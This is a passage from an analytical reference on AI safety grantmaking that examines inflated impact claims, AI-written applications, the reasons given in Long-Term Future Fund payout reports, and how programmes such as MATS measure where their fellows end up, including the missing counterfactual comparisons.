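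The most serious challenge came from a researcher funded mostly by US government grants. In their experience, those grants require no careful argument about consequences, and the result is "disastrous". They said applicants compete on how well they know the agency and its likely reviewers, who approve whatever sounds like good work to people doing similar work. The researcher had found funders connected to effective altruism much better because they ask how a project will lead to benefits. They thought every funder creates some pressure to exaggerate, and that the remedy is a reviewer who is good at detecting exaggeration. They would keep the question but tell applicants that they don't need a grand narrative, since the fund may see a use for their work that they have missed.

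Elizabeth and this critic both object to rewarding inside knowledge, but they disagree about whether an impact question reduces the advantage of having it. An outsider with a good argument can use the question to make a case that a reviewer wouldn't have thought of, but an outsider who doesn't know how much to claim may lose to someone who does. Both probably happen. How often is unknown, because Elizabeth had "no idea how representative I am" and the commenters were self-selected. The pressure on some applicants is real, but these accounts don't show that those who resist it lose grants. A fund could test this by randomly giving half its applicants the old question and half the percentile version, then comparing who applies, what they claim and who wins. No fund appears to have published such a trial.

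### When AI writes the application

When Elizabeth complained about the time it takes to learn the game, applicants still wrote most of their own persuasive paragraphs. AI can now write them with almost no effort from the applicant, and companies such as Grantable have offered LTFF applicants help to "draft narratives". This could in principle improve accuracy, because the detector's builders could spend the time calling officials instead of polishing a paragraph. But a well-written application is now much weaker evidence of care and ability than it used to be.

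The best figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places people with AI safety mentors. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. Staff ran the written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that, of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, 37% had at least one answer that Pangram flagged with high confidence. The rate was about 51% for answers on technical governance and 33% to 38% for those on empirical research.

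Pangram also flagged 22% of the answers in which applicants explained their reasoning about theories of change. Mentors later put 5.1% of those applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 9.7% of applicants whose answers looked human. So AI-written arguments about impact did not, on average, help people get in. However, MATS couldn't tell whether the selection process penalised AI text or whether the people who relied on it were weaker candidates. Pangram also makes mistakes, particularly with people who write English as a second language and use AI for editing. Anyone who used AI well enough to escape detection was counted as human, so we can't tell from these figures whether skilful use helps.

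Much of the early judging was also automated. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against set criteria before any mentor saw them. Pangram's score predicted success less well among applicants who reached the mentors, because many applicants with flagged answers were no longer in the pool.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small new fund for research on AI systems that willingly accept human correction, received over 100 applications for its first round. They requested more than $2.4 million in total, and the fund planned to give at most $150,000. Its only manager, Max Harms, writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) that obviously AI-written text counts against an applicant. It might mean only that the person is busy or speaks little English, but it could also mean that they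 lack skill or motivation, or have told an AI agent to find money. Harms doesn't object to AI help if the application is as good as a human expert's. A persuasive, well-written application would therefore avoid this penalty even if it inflated its claims.

Harms, a grantmaker, expects most applications to be attempts at persuasion and many to contain outright lies. This is a working assumption, not a count of lies found, but it affects the decisions. Harms often learns more from who applicants are than from what they write, and held video calls with the finalists who were hardest to judge. Harms also hopes to buy mostly indirect benefits. If $25,000 moves someone from making AI more powerful to making it safer, the career change would matter far more than the project. Harms therefore looks for people who cared about the subject before the fund existed, because prior interest is harder to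 fake than a paragraph about future plans.

After making notes on each application, Harms had Anthropic's Claude assess 93 of them independently. Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an applicant was promising in 21% of cases, and Harms more often came round to Claude's view than the reverse. But Claude was often impressed when it could run an applicant's code and confirm a technical claim, such as how many tests the software passed. Harms was not worried about applicants faking claims of that kind. An AI reader can check direct claims easily, but it has as much trouble as a human verifying whether a project will draw talented people into the field.

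The same change is happening in ordinary hiring. Tom MacWright, quoted by Willison (2026), described job applications with AI-written text that linked to AI-written websites and projects, and complained that he learned nothing about the applicants from them. Employers and funders who stop trusting text will rely more on reputation and personal acquaintance, which the researcher on government grants disliked. Harms admits that this gives well-known people more money than is ideal and makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders, but sees no way to avoid it.

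For the second round, Harms has told applicants to treat their applications as public and counts a request for privacy slightly against them. Publicity will let colleagues challenge inflated claims, at least about the past, but it will also let later applicants study what succeeded. Harms already suspects some people of having an AI insert references to the manager's own writings.

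## What public grant write-ups show about the reasons that get funded

Some funders publish their reasons for making a grant, so outsiders can see what persuaded them, or at least what they were willing to say in public. For AI safety, the most useful source is the LTFF's payout reports, which list the grants made in each period and explain some of them.

### The public record

The Long-Term Future Fund's early reports explained its grants in more detail than its later ones. Its *April 2019* report (2019) gave reasoning for a round of 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues said they had written less about each of their 34 grantees because the fund was making more grants and its managers were short of time. They expected to give most later grants a single sentence.

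The next report covered January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out 327 grants, recommended $13.0 million in funding and accepted 50% of applications, not counting those it rejected without a full review. Bergal (2023) reported that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Fifty-two grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

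Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covered May 2023 to March 2024. They discussed seven grants at some length and listed the others in a table, with a line or two on the purpose of each. Another 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked not to be reported publicly, and 25 appeared anonymously.

Other funders' records are better for tracking money than for learning why grants were made. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants on its funds' public pages. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts it recommends, which it calculates from numbers entered by its funders and recommenders. Manifund hosts public project pages where applicants make their own case. Its database, *Trace*, gathers AI safety grants from public sources and lets readers browse them by funder or recipient. It shows who paid whom but can't supply reasons that a funder never published. Lightcone Commons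 released a report on its first round in 2026, but the platform's evaluators decide who may read their assessments, which they write mainly for funders.

### Sorting the reasons

The table below sorts the reasons given for 20 AI safety grants, 15 from the December 2021 report and five from the March 2024 report. The sorting is this reference's own interpretation. A grant counts under every reason the grantmaker gave for it, so most grants appear more than once. The table leaves out a 2021 grant that came with no explanation, and a grant to Logan Smith because the debate about it, described below, concerns finished work.

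| Reason | What counts | December 2021 (15 grants) | March 2024 (5 grants) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the person | The record, ability or references of the grantee, a mentor or a team | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Researcher development | The grantee would learn, gain a qualification or have more time for research | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Direct result | The research or tool would itself help to make AI safer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
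| Field-building | Other people would join the field or work better in it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Information value | The funder or others would learn something useful for later decisions | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy | The work, or the grantee's later career, might influence governments | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust in the person is by far the most common reason. In 2021 the fund gave an anonymous researcher $90,000 for six months of work and explained the grant only by saying that the researcher had a strong track record in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Evan Hubinger, who assessed several of the grants, wrote that John Wentworth, a regular grantee, had done consistently impressive work, so open-ended research was fine. Neither explanation includes a theory of change. Weighting the grants by size makes little difference. Trust was a reason for 69% of the $1.39 million,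 and a direct result was a reason for 29%.

Some of these grants could have been classified differently. Noemi Dreksler received $99,551 to run surveys on AI governance, partly because Bergal hoped that a specialist could supply data cheaply whenever someone needed it for a decision. The table lists this reason under information value, but another reader might call the survey findings a direct result. Reclassifying two or three grants would change the order of the lower rows but leave trust well ahead.

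None of the 20 explanations includes a probability that the hoped-for benefit will happen. When a reader asked in 2023 how often the fund's managers made explicit cost-effectiveness calculations, a staff member guessed 5–20% of grants. Without a stated probability, nobody can later show that a grantmaker or applicant was too optimistic. About half of the explanations do mention a doubt or a gap in the evidence. Hubinger, for instance, worried that fellows from other disciplines might not stay in AI safety after a $305,000 summer programme, and funded it partly to find out whether they would.

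If managers mostly fund people they trust, an inflated claim about impact may bring in less money than the economic models suggest, because a manager who already admires someone's research doesn't need such a claim to fund it. But applicants can exaggerate their track records too, and newcomers have little record to show. The count may also overstate how much trust mattered, because a busy manager can write "strong track record" in seconds, while fairly explaining why a research direction might work takes much longer.

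### Where the policy claims are

The managers gave policy as a reason for only two of the 20 grants, and both times the grantee's possible career was part of the argument. Chad DeChant, who received $90,000 to finish a doctorate, hoped to combine technical safety work with policy. Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student, was studying technical questions relevant to AI governance, and the managers thought the degree would be useful for careers in policy and elsewhere. They did not argue in any of the 20 explanations that a particular project would lead to a particular rule.

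Such arguments do appear in the March 2024 table. Palisade Research received $98,000 and planned two or three demonstrations for policymakers in time for Senator Chuck Schumer's effort to pass an AI bill. The Existential Risk Observatory received $24,484 for events with experts, politicians and journalists "in order to inform and influence policymaking." Scott Viteri received $10,000 in computing funds for a new training technique, with the goal of demonstrating it convincingly enough that OpenAI or Anthropic would use it in its next large training run.

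These descriptions usually come from the grantees' applications, occasionally edited by fund managers, so they are the closest the reports come to applicants' own claims about indirect impact. They state goals but not the odds of reaching them, and an ambitious goal isn't necessarily inflated. Viteri's goal would be fairly easy to check, since a company either used the technique or didn't, but "influence policymaking" would be much harder. Other entries contain no claim. One $40,000 grant is described only as "Project support", so a reader can't tell how detailed an argument the managers had for it.

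The fullest policy argument in either report is about voting reform. In 2021 the fund gave $50,000 to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Adam Gleave, the fund manager responsible for the grant, considered each possible route to long-term impact. The group had won campaigns in two American cities at about $10 a voter. Gleave was confident it could win in more, but thought most local governments mattered little for the long-term future. Changing presidential elections would be much harder. Gleave settled on a slower route, in which approval voting works well in cities and new international institutions or countries then copy it.

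That chain is still long and has no probabilities attached, but a reader can see which steps had already happened and which Gleave only hoped for, and can disagree with any of them. The March 2024 table has nothing similar for its AI policy grants.

### Backing people whose plans the managers doubted

Mukobi's grant is a clear example of a fund paying for something other than the stated project. The fund offered $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, where Mukobi would research how technical work could support AI governance. Some managers were sceptical of the proposed research and unsure whether master's degrees were worth funding. They decided that weak research directions weren't a serious problem for a grant meant to build skills and a career.

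They then compared Mukobi with the weakest MATS graduates they would still fund. They thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than a typical MATS graduate and better at working out which questions mattered. They also expected university life to be less isolating than independent research, though it might provide less mentoring on alignment. Zhang and colleagues report that Mukobi published several papers, won places on four of six doctoral programmes and finished early, so the fund didn't pay the full amount. These are good results for a career grant, but we can't tell from them what would have happened without the money.

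Inflating the research claims would probably not have helped Mukobi, because the managers had already discounted the research as a reason to fund the grant. They relied on grades, earlier internships and the experience of starting a student group, all of which they could check. Judgments about character are harder to check, but the managers made those themselves rather than taking them from the application.

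In the report for January 2022 to April 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and was then a manager of the fund, explained a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner for a year of alignment research. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's work, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach that looked fruitless. Habryka thought it was more important to reward work that proved a grantmaker partly wrong than work with predictable effects.

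Habryka didn't accept the theory of change and funded the work because of what it had already produced, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding a persuasive theory. But only someone with earlier work can benefit from this, and Turner had already received several grants from the fund. A first-time applicant with an equally unfashionable idea would have had to persuade Habryka in advance.

### One enthusiastic manager

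In 2023 the fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains about 15 projects for the AI safety community, including a map of organisations in the field and a website that answers common questions. The fund manager who led the investigation strongly supported this field-building grant, but two others who looked at it in detail weren't convinced that it was good enough.

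Habryka wasn't especially enthusiastic about any single project in the bundle, but had heard of many people who had benefited from the group's help. Habryka also believed that good infrastructure work is often diffuse support that outsiders can't easily see. One member, for example, had helped moderate an online community for viewers of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The sceptics thought the group was trying to do too much. They also worried that the grant could do harm, because newcomers who learned about AI safety through mediocre websites would think less of the field.

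The grant passed the managers' vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund tends to approve a grant when one manager is very excited about it and the others are more neutral. They think such grants are more likely to be rare, large successes than grants that everyone mildly likes.

The rule makes overestimates more likely, because the optimizer's curse applies to different managers' ratings of one project as well as to estimates of several projects. A fund that acted only on its most enthusiastic manager's rating would regularly overestimate its grants, even if no applicant exaggerated. The LTFF's rule is milder, because the other managers also vote. The enthusiast may also know something the others don't, as Habryka did about the people the group had helped. But under this rule, an applicant benefits more from exciting one manager than from satisfying all of them, and a bold claim is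 more likely than a careful one to excite a manager.

The belief in diffuse support is also hard to test. Help that users can name makes the grant look good, but users may fail to name help because it was hard to see. A survey could have asked newcomers which resources they used and what they would have done without them. It would have missed people who left because the websites put them off, but it would have been better evidence than what managers happened to hear.

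### A dispute over finished work

The March 2024 report includes a disagreement about research that the fund had already paid for. Logan Smith received $40,000, originally to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, praised work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a neural network's activity into parts that people can interpret, and wrote that it was quite similar to research Anthropic published. Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Zhang's impression was that both groups' work on the technique included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

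When Zhang circulated a draft, a senior figure in technical AI safety strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable. The two groups had published at around the same time, but the critic thought only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the technique worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it, and published the objection beside the original claim.

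Part of the dispute is about counterfactual impact. If Anthropic's paper would have appeared anyway and persuaded everyone by itself, the independent work may have added little, however good it was. If the independent researchers found something Anthropic missed, or trained people Anthropic then needed, their work may have added a lot. Hiring by Anthropic suggests the company valued their skills, but it doesn't show that a safer model resulted. Two informed people couldn't agree on the credit even with both papers in front of them, so an applicant's estimate before the work begins must be very uncertain.

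Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders during 2024 weakened the case for the technique. Zhang couldn't have known this in early 2024, so the praise may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time. It was inflated only if the evidence available to Zhang supported a weaker claim, as the critic believed.

The LTFF also stood to gain if its past grants looked important. It still relied on donations, and Zhang hoped the highlighted grants would help donors decide whether to give. A funder that reports to donors is therefore in much the same position as an applicant. Zhang deserves credit for including the criticism, since leaving it out would have been easy and few donors would have noticed.

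### Managers who expected strategic applicants

Grantmakers know that applicants respond to incentives. Lightcone Commons tells prospective funders that applicants are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively" and that few signs of quality are hard to game. In the December 2021 report, Bergal explained a $250,000 grant for a four-year biology degree, meant to lead to work on preventing biological catastrophes. The student had a positive reference from a researcher and showed a reasonable understanding of the subject in conversation. But Bergal worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who "feign interest in a priority cause," though Bergal didn't accuse this student of doing so.

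Parikh described a subtler problem in the report for January 2022 to April 2023. The fund gave $72,827 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a two-day workshop to interest Japanese AI researchers in safety. Parikh found the theory of change straightforward. But an organisation with its own money has a reason to ask funders to pay for the project they will like most, even if it would have run that project anyway. The grant then frees up money for something the funder would like less. For this and other reasons, Parikh cut the workshop's estimated cost-effectiveness to about a quarter, but warned that this figure wasn't very reliable.

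In Parikh's example, everything the application says about the workshop could be accurate, and the funder would still overestimate its own contribution if it forgot to ask what the organisation would do without the money. Fact-checking the proposal wouldn't reveal this mistake, so a discount like Parikh's is a better remedy, but most of the explanations in these reports don't include one.

### What newer write-ups add

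The LTFF reports discussed so far cover grants made up to March 2024. Some more recent write-ups rely more on results that applicants already have. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs its own grants programme, announced $50,000 for Markus Englund's software to detect fabricated data. The blog's grantmakers often receive such proposals and don't always expect them to succeed, but Englund had already built the tool, scanned 92 published papers and found irregularities in five. Two of those five had been corrected and a third seemed likely to be retracted. The project isn't about AI safety, but a proposal to detect deceptive AI models could offer the same sort of evidence.

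*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, after an earlier $27,000, for research on AI systems that accept correction. The largest award described, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that accept updates. Harms called it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but also wrote that none of the year's publications was a huge leap. Such measured judgments are easier to make about finished work than about a plan. Harms also left out several of the subject's best-known thinkers, including some of its most important contributors, to save a small budget for people who were not yet well known. A funder can therefore judge by past work without always favouring well-known people.

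Publishing the reasons for grant decisions takes time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and grant evaluator, wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had no time that year to update the long review of non-profits he used to publish annually. The LTFF also cited lack of time for its shorter explanations in 2021. If the number of applications keeps growing, funders may explain fewer decisions even though there are more for outsiders to examine.

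### What the record leaves out

The published reasons are the funder's and may differ from the applicant's. A manager might have ignored an extravagant theory of change, or accepted it and repeated it as their own judgment. The December 2021 report quotes at length from Dreksler's application, but for other grants few readers can compare the funder's reasons with the application. The March 2024 explanations were also written partly in hindsight. Zhang wrote all seven, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed the explanations. Several include outcomes that were unknown when the fund made its decision, and managers may remember their reasons differently once a grant has gone well.

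The lack of information about rejected applications is an even bigger gap. Trust in the person was a reason for 14 of the 20 grants, but if the managers trusted rejected applicants just as often, trust didn't decide who won. The same applies to claims about policy or field-building. Zhang has written separately about projects that looked good at first but that the fund rejected, often because of surprising private information. The files on those projects may contain some of the best evidence about exaggeration, but neither the applicants nor the fund have much reason to publish it.

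Publication was also optional, and the fund showed its reports to grantees before releasing them, which discourages blunt criticism. Some people need privacy because their work could be dangerous if widely known. Zhang suspected that others asked for anonymity because having a public funding source can be a nuisance, and thought this made it harder for everyone to judge what was going on. Another manager disagreed with Zhang's growing scepticism about anonymous grants.

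A funder with complete application files could run a much better test. Staff could take a random sample of accepted and rejected applications, remove the names, and ask outside readers to rate how far each claim goes beyond the evidence offered for it. They could then check whether applicants who overstated more were funded more often than others with similar records. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders and evaluators on the platform can see applications by default, so they already have much of the material for such a study.

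## Training and upskilling grants: what outcome counts can show

In nine of the 20 LTFF grant explanations sorted earlier, the managers gave the grantee's development as a reason for the grant. That reason could support almost any independent project. Suppose a software engineer asks for $40,000 to spend six months on a new way to detect deceptive models. Even if the method fails, the engineer can honestly report having learned a lot. The same would be true after six months on a worse idea, so the claim does little to help a fund choose between proposals.

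A fund could check whether the engineer learned more than they would have in a job or on a cheaper course, and whether they later used the skills on AI safety. It would have to wait a year or more to find out, and funders rarely follow up. In 2023 the LTFF's staff told a reader that they were evaluating past upskilling grants and expected to publish the results eventually, but none appear to have been published before the fund closed. Most people learn something from six months of research, so an applicant who claims they will learn from the grant is usually right, but they can overstate how much with little risk of being caught.

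### The case for paying people to learn

Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and money alone doesn't produce more of them. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says that without programmes like it, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would "still struggle to scale even with extra cash."

Some small early grants have had large results. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient, on the history of MATS. Coefficient made its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019. MATS was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford, and a funder who demanded proof of impact would have turned them down. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni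 work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says many of Coefficient's most important grantees didn't look important at first.

The same is true of individuals. Marius Hobbhahn started doing safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant, paused a doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) tells this story and several others. Bergal argues that training and field-building are still badly underrated, and works on the Coefficient team that funds them. That team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

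Bergal's team also surveyed 329 people in 2023, most of whom worked in the field or were likely to. It asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, which could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Even so, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS, which was still new.

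This survey is good evidence that programmes influence people who enter the field. It's weaker evidence of how many people enter because of them, since the team didn't survey people who attended the same events but went into other fields. Programmes can also help people who would have entered the field anyway. One contributor to Bergal's post, who had received a career grant from Coefficient, would "probably" have found a way into AI governance without it, but became useful much faster with the help.

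Adam Gleave reached a similar view of the doctoral students the Long-Term Future Fund supported. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Gleave argued that doctorates teach research skills well and provide a valuable credential. But most talented students can get the money elsewhere, so Gleave expected that the fund's grants had usually let people start a doctorate sooner without changing their long-run careers. Gleave also worried that the people who did need the fund's money would disproportionately be those whom other funders had rejected.

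### Counting who stayed

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do, and its figures show how much the result depends on what staff count. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruitment notice, said that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives about 80% of alumni, with no cut-off date, and Berger's version adds "full-time". All three could be true, but they are different claims, and such differences can change the figure considerably. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers an extended programme for 36 scholars, 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months afterwards and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so a writer could fairly report either 61% or 83%.

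Non-response can matter even more. For the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, staff surveyed roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes in 2024 and got 72 replies (46%). Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were working on AI alignment or control. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, and MATS staff set out to narrow it by looking up where each person worked, which is usually public information.

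The 78% also included 29% who were doing independent research. Some independent researchers live on grants. If a funder pays for someone's training and then for their research, the second grant makes the first look successful, even though no employer or outside customer has yet decided to pay for the person's skills. The research may still be excellent, but a placement count doesn't measure its quality.

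When the survey asked alumni about counterfactual impact, 78% of those who replied reported that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those two words cover everything from a slim chance to near certainty, so the combined figure is hard to use. Some individual answers were much firmer, such as "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Hobbhahn, who gave that answer, is in a good position to know but can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the programme. The LTFF could also claim part of the credit for Apollo, as could the person who gave Hobbhahn a book about superintelligence in the first week of university.

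In late 2025 MATS surveyed alumni again, and 123 responded. MATS warns that respondents were probably the more engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. When explaining how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. Better skills can let a researcher do work that would otherwise have gone undone. A stronger résumé saves employers time in finding good people, but it may otherwise only help its owner beat an equally good candidate to a job.

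Outsiders have collected less data. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay gathered more than 600 profiles of alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that the average fellowship kept about as many people in the field as MATS did. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and called the results directional. The data cover only alumni who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may have less reason to list it. About a fifth of the alumni had attended more than one fellowship, so two programmes may count the same person's job as their own success.

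Other figures are harder to interpret. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. A critic complained that it did not define an impactful role or give a denominator or method. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that some organisations' placement rates differed between their lists of accomplishments and their recruitment pages, but attributed this to old figures staying online, not malice. ML4Good, another training programme, responded to the same debate by publishing its survey's response rate and its full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but planned to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

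The fullest outside check of LTFF grants is old and covers more than training. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web for the results of 23 grants made at least two years earlier. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. Sempere found very little about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Some projects that seemed to have disappeared turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find results, so a lack of visible results was poor evidence that a grant had failed. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better.

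In that review, Sempere rated a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety more successful than expected, because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. It was still uncertain whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher, so the good rating didn't show that the grant had indirect impact.

Funders may be using more ambitious estimates than these data can support. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations, chosen from 474 applications, in a funding round on careers and effective giving that wasn't limited to AI safety. It used models to estimate an average social return of roughly 5,500 times the money spent, and called this figure early and uncertain. Such estimates depend heavily on how many people would have changed careers anyway. Coefficient Giving also reported that applicants varied widely in how they monitored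 their outcomes, and it is considering clearer standards.

### The applicants who just missed

Clay called counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and publicly invited people to work out what share of fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no evidence that anyone had done so. No public study appears to compare people accepted by a safety programme with those it narrowly rejected.

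Outcome counts for MATS need a comparison group because the programme picks people who were already likely to succeed. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty could teach its participants nothing and still report impressive careers. Applicants who narrowly missed selection would be a better comparison group than all rejected applicants, many of whom were much weaker than those accepted.

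MATS has the material for such a study. It put 63 people on the waiting list for its summer 2026 programme, according to an analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026). In three earlier cohorts, what staff knew from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These figures cover only people who were admitted, so they don't prove that people on the waiting list were just as good, but they suggest that chance plays a large part in decisions near the cutoff. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who won a place after being rejected by eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to and by two other fellowships.

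MATS staff could compare the 63 people on the waiting list, leaving out any who later got a place, with the 63 who only just received offers. If about 70% of each group ended up in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 16 percentage points. One cohort would be enough to detect a 30-point effect. Staff would need to combine several to detect a 10-point effect, but that wouldn't take long because MATS now runs three programmes a year. MATS already tracks its fellows' papers and citations, as described in its *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, and could do the same for the people on the waiting list.

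Some rejected applicants apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. Some near-misses will get into MATS later, or into another fellowship, so the comparison will measure the value of a place this year over a place next year or somewhere else. That would understate the value of having such programmes at all, but it would still be the right number for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places.

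The leaders of these programmes have two serious objections. One is that MATS exists mainly to get people into the field faster, so counting who would have arrived eventually misses its purpose. Recording when each person starts their first safety job would address this. The other is from an ML4Good organiser, who thinks the best three people on a course of 15 often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Near-misses resemble the weakest people who got in, so comparing those two groups can't show what the course did for the best participants. But outstanding applicants also have the most alternatives, so the course may have changed their careers less.

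Admitting applicants by lottery when staff can't confidently rank them would give cleaner evidence of a programme's impact. MATS's leaders resist the idea because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and because the leaders think AI is moving too fast to use a cohort for an experiment. Coefficient has reportedly investigated MATS's impact several times without publishing the results. Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a programme or its funder, but doubts that such a team would be easy to hire.

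### What 80 placements might be worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing comparison could matter. Suppose a programme costs $4 million and trains 100 fellows, 80 of whom then get jobs in AI safety. It can truthfully report a cost of $50,000 per placement. But if 50 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, and half of the other 30 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the programme made 15 net additions to the field, at about $267,000 each.

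The same 80 placements are compatible with very different results:

| Would have entered anyway | Took a job an equal candidate would have filled | Net additions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 of the other 60 | 54 | $74,000 |
| 50 | 15 of the other 30 | 15 | $267,000 |
| 70 | 5 of the other 10 | 5 | $800,000 |

Paying $267,000 per net addition may still be a bargain if a good researcher is worth far more than that to the field. The calculation also leaves out some benefits. The candidates who lost out may have filled other safety jobs that would have stayed empty, in which case the programme added more people than the table shows. If one of the 15 founds an organisation that brings in 20 more people, the total more than doubles, though this again depends on where those 20 would otherwise have worked.

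It also leaves out speed. Suppose the 50 who would have come anyway each start six months sooner. That adds 25 years of work, or 12.5 if half of them take jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. The 15 additions contribute 75 years of work over five years, so earlier starts account for about 14% of the total, using the lower figure. If only the next two years matter, the 15 contribute 30 years and the share rises to about 29%. People who expect dangerous AI very soon have good reason to care about speed, but even on the two-year figures most of the benefit comes from people who wouldn't otherwise have entered.

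A programme can accurately report "80% placed" without inflating its impact. It inflates its impact when it claims credit for all of those careers while knowing that many of the fellows had other ways into the field. An applicant for an individual grant can make the same mistake by attributing all their future work in the field to six months' funding.

### Promises that can fail

The engineer requesting $40,000 could make the training claim testable by writing down a few things before the money arrives, most usefully what they will do if the fund rejects the request. They might list any job offers, other grant applications and savings, and let the fund check them. The LTFF had similar information when it gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in 2021. Elders wasn't a British citizen and was ineligible for most other funding, so Gleave worried much less than usual that other funders had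 already turned down a weak candidate.

The engineer could also agree to a test of the skills they plan to learn. By the third month, they might reproduce the main result of a published paper named in the application. At the end, a researcher who doesn't know them could set a similar problem and grade the answer. The fund would have to choose the test carefully. In three cohorts, MATS found that applicants' scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the work of those who did. A narrow test would also tempt the engineer to practise for it and neglect everything else, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers.

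For the career claim, the engineer could name a date and a result, such as a full-time safety job within a year of finishing, paid for by someone other than the original funder. They should also state what would persuade them to stop, for instance failing the test and getting no interviews from ten applications. Finding out that one is unsuited to research is a good use of a small grant, even though it counts as a failure in placement figures. One MATS graduate reported leaving the program feeling out of place in the field, and wondered whether that was "a realization for the better".

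The fund would have to ask every applicant, including those it rejects, for permission to send the same short questionnaire 18 months later. It could pay people to reply, since those who have left the field have little reason to answer. Sempere kept most of the LTFF evaluations private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. A fund could avoid that harm by publishing only the totals for each group.

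## Few funders and few grantmakers: what the staffing and spending figures show

AI safety funders have few staff to check applicants' savings, set tests and send out questionnaires 18 months later. That shortage could make inflated claims more rewarding, because a grantmaker with hundreds of applications to read and tens of millions of dollars to spend can't check much. Nobody outside the funders has good data on how serious the shortage is.

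### The money and the people

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to a guide from 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving alone donated over $400 million in 2025 and plans to donate over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient shared the 2025 figure privately with the guide's writer and hadn't published it as of August 2026. Coefficient also funds 80,000 Hours, so these figures are close to self-reported.

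These AI safety figures are consistent with Coefficient Giving's published totals for all causes. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. If the AI safety figures are right, the field would account for about two-fifths of Coefficient's giving in 2025 and half in 2026.

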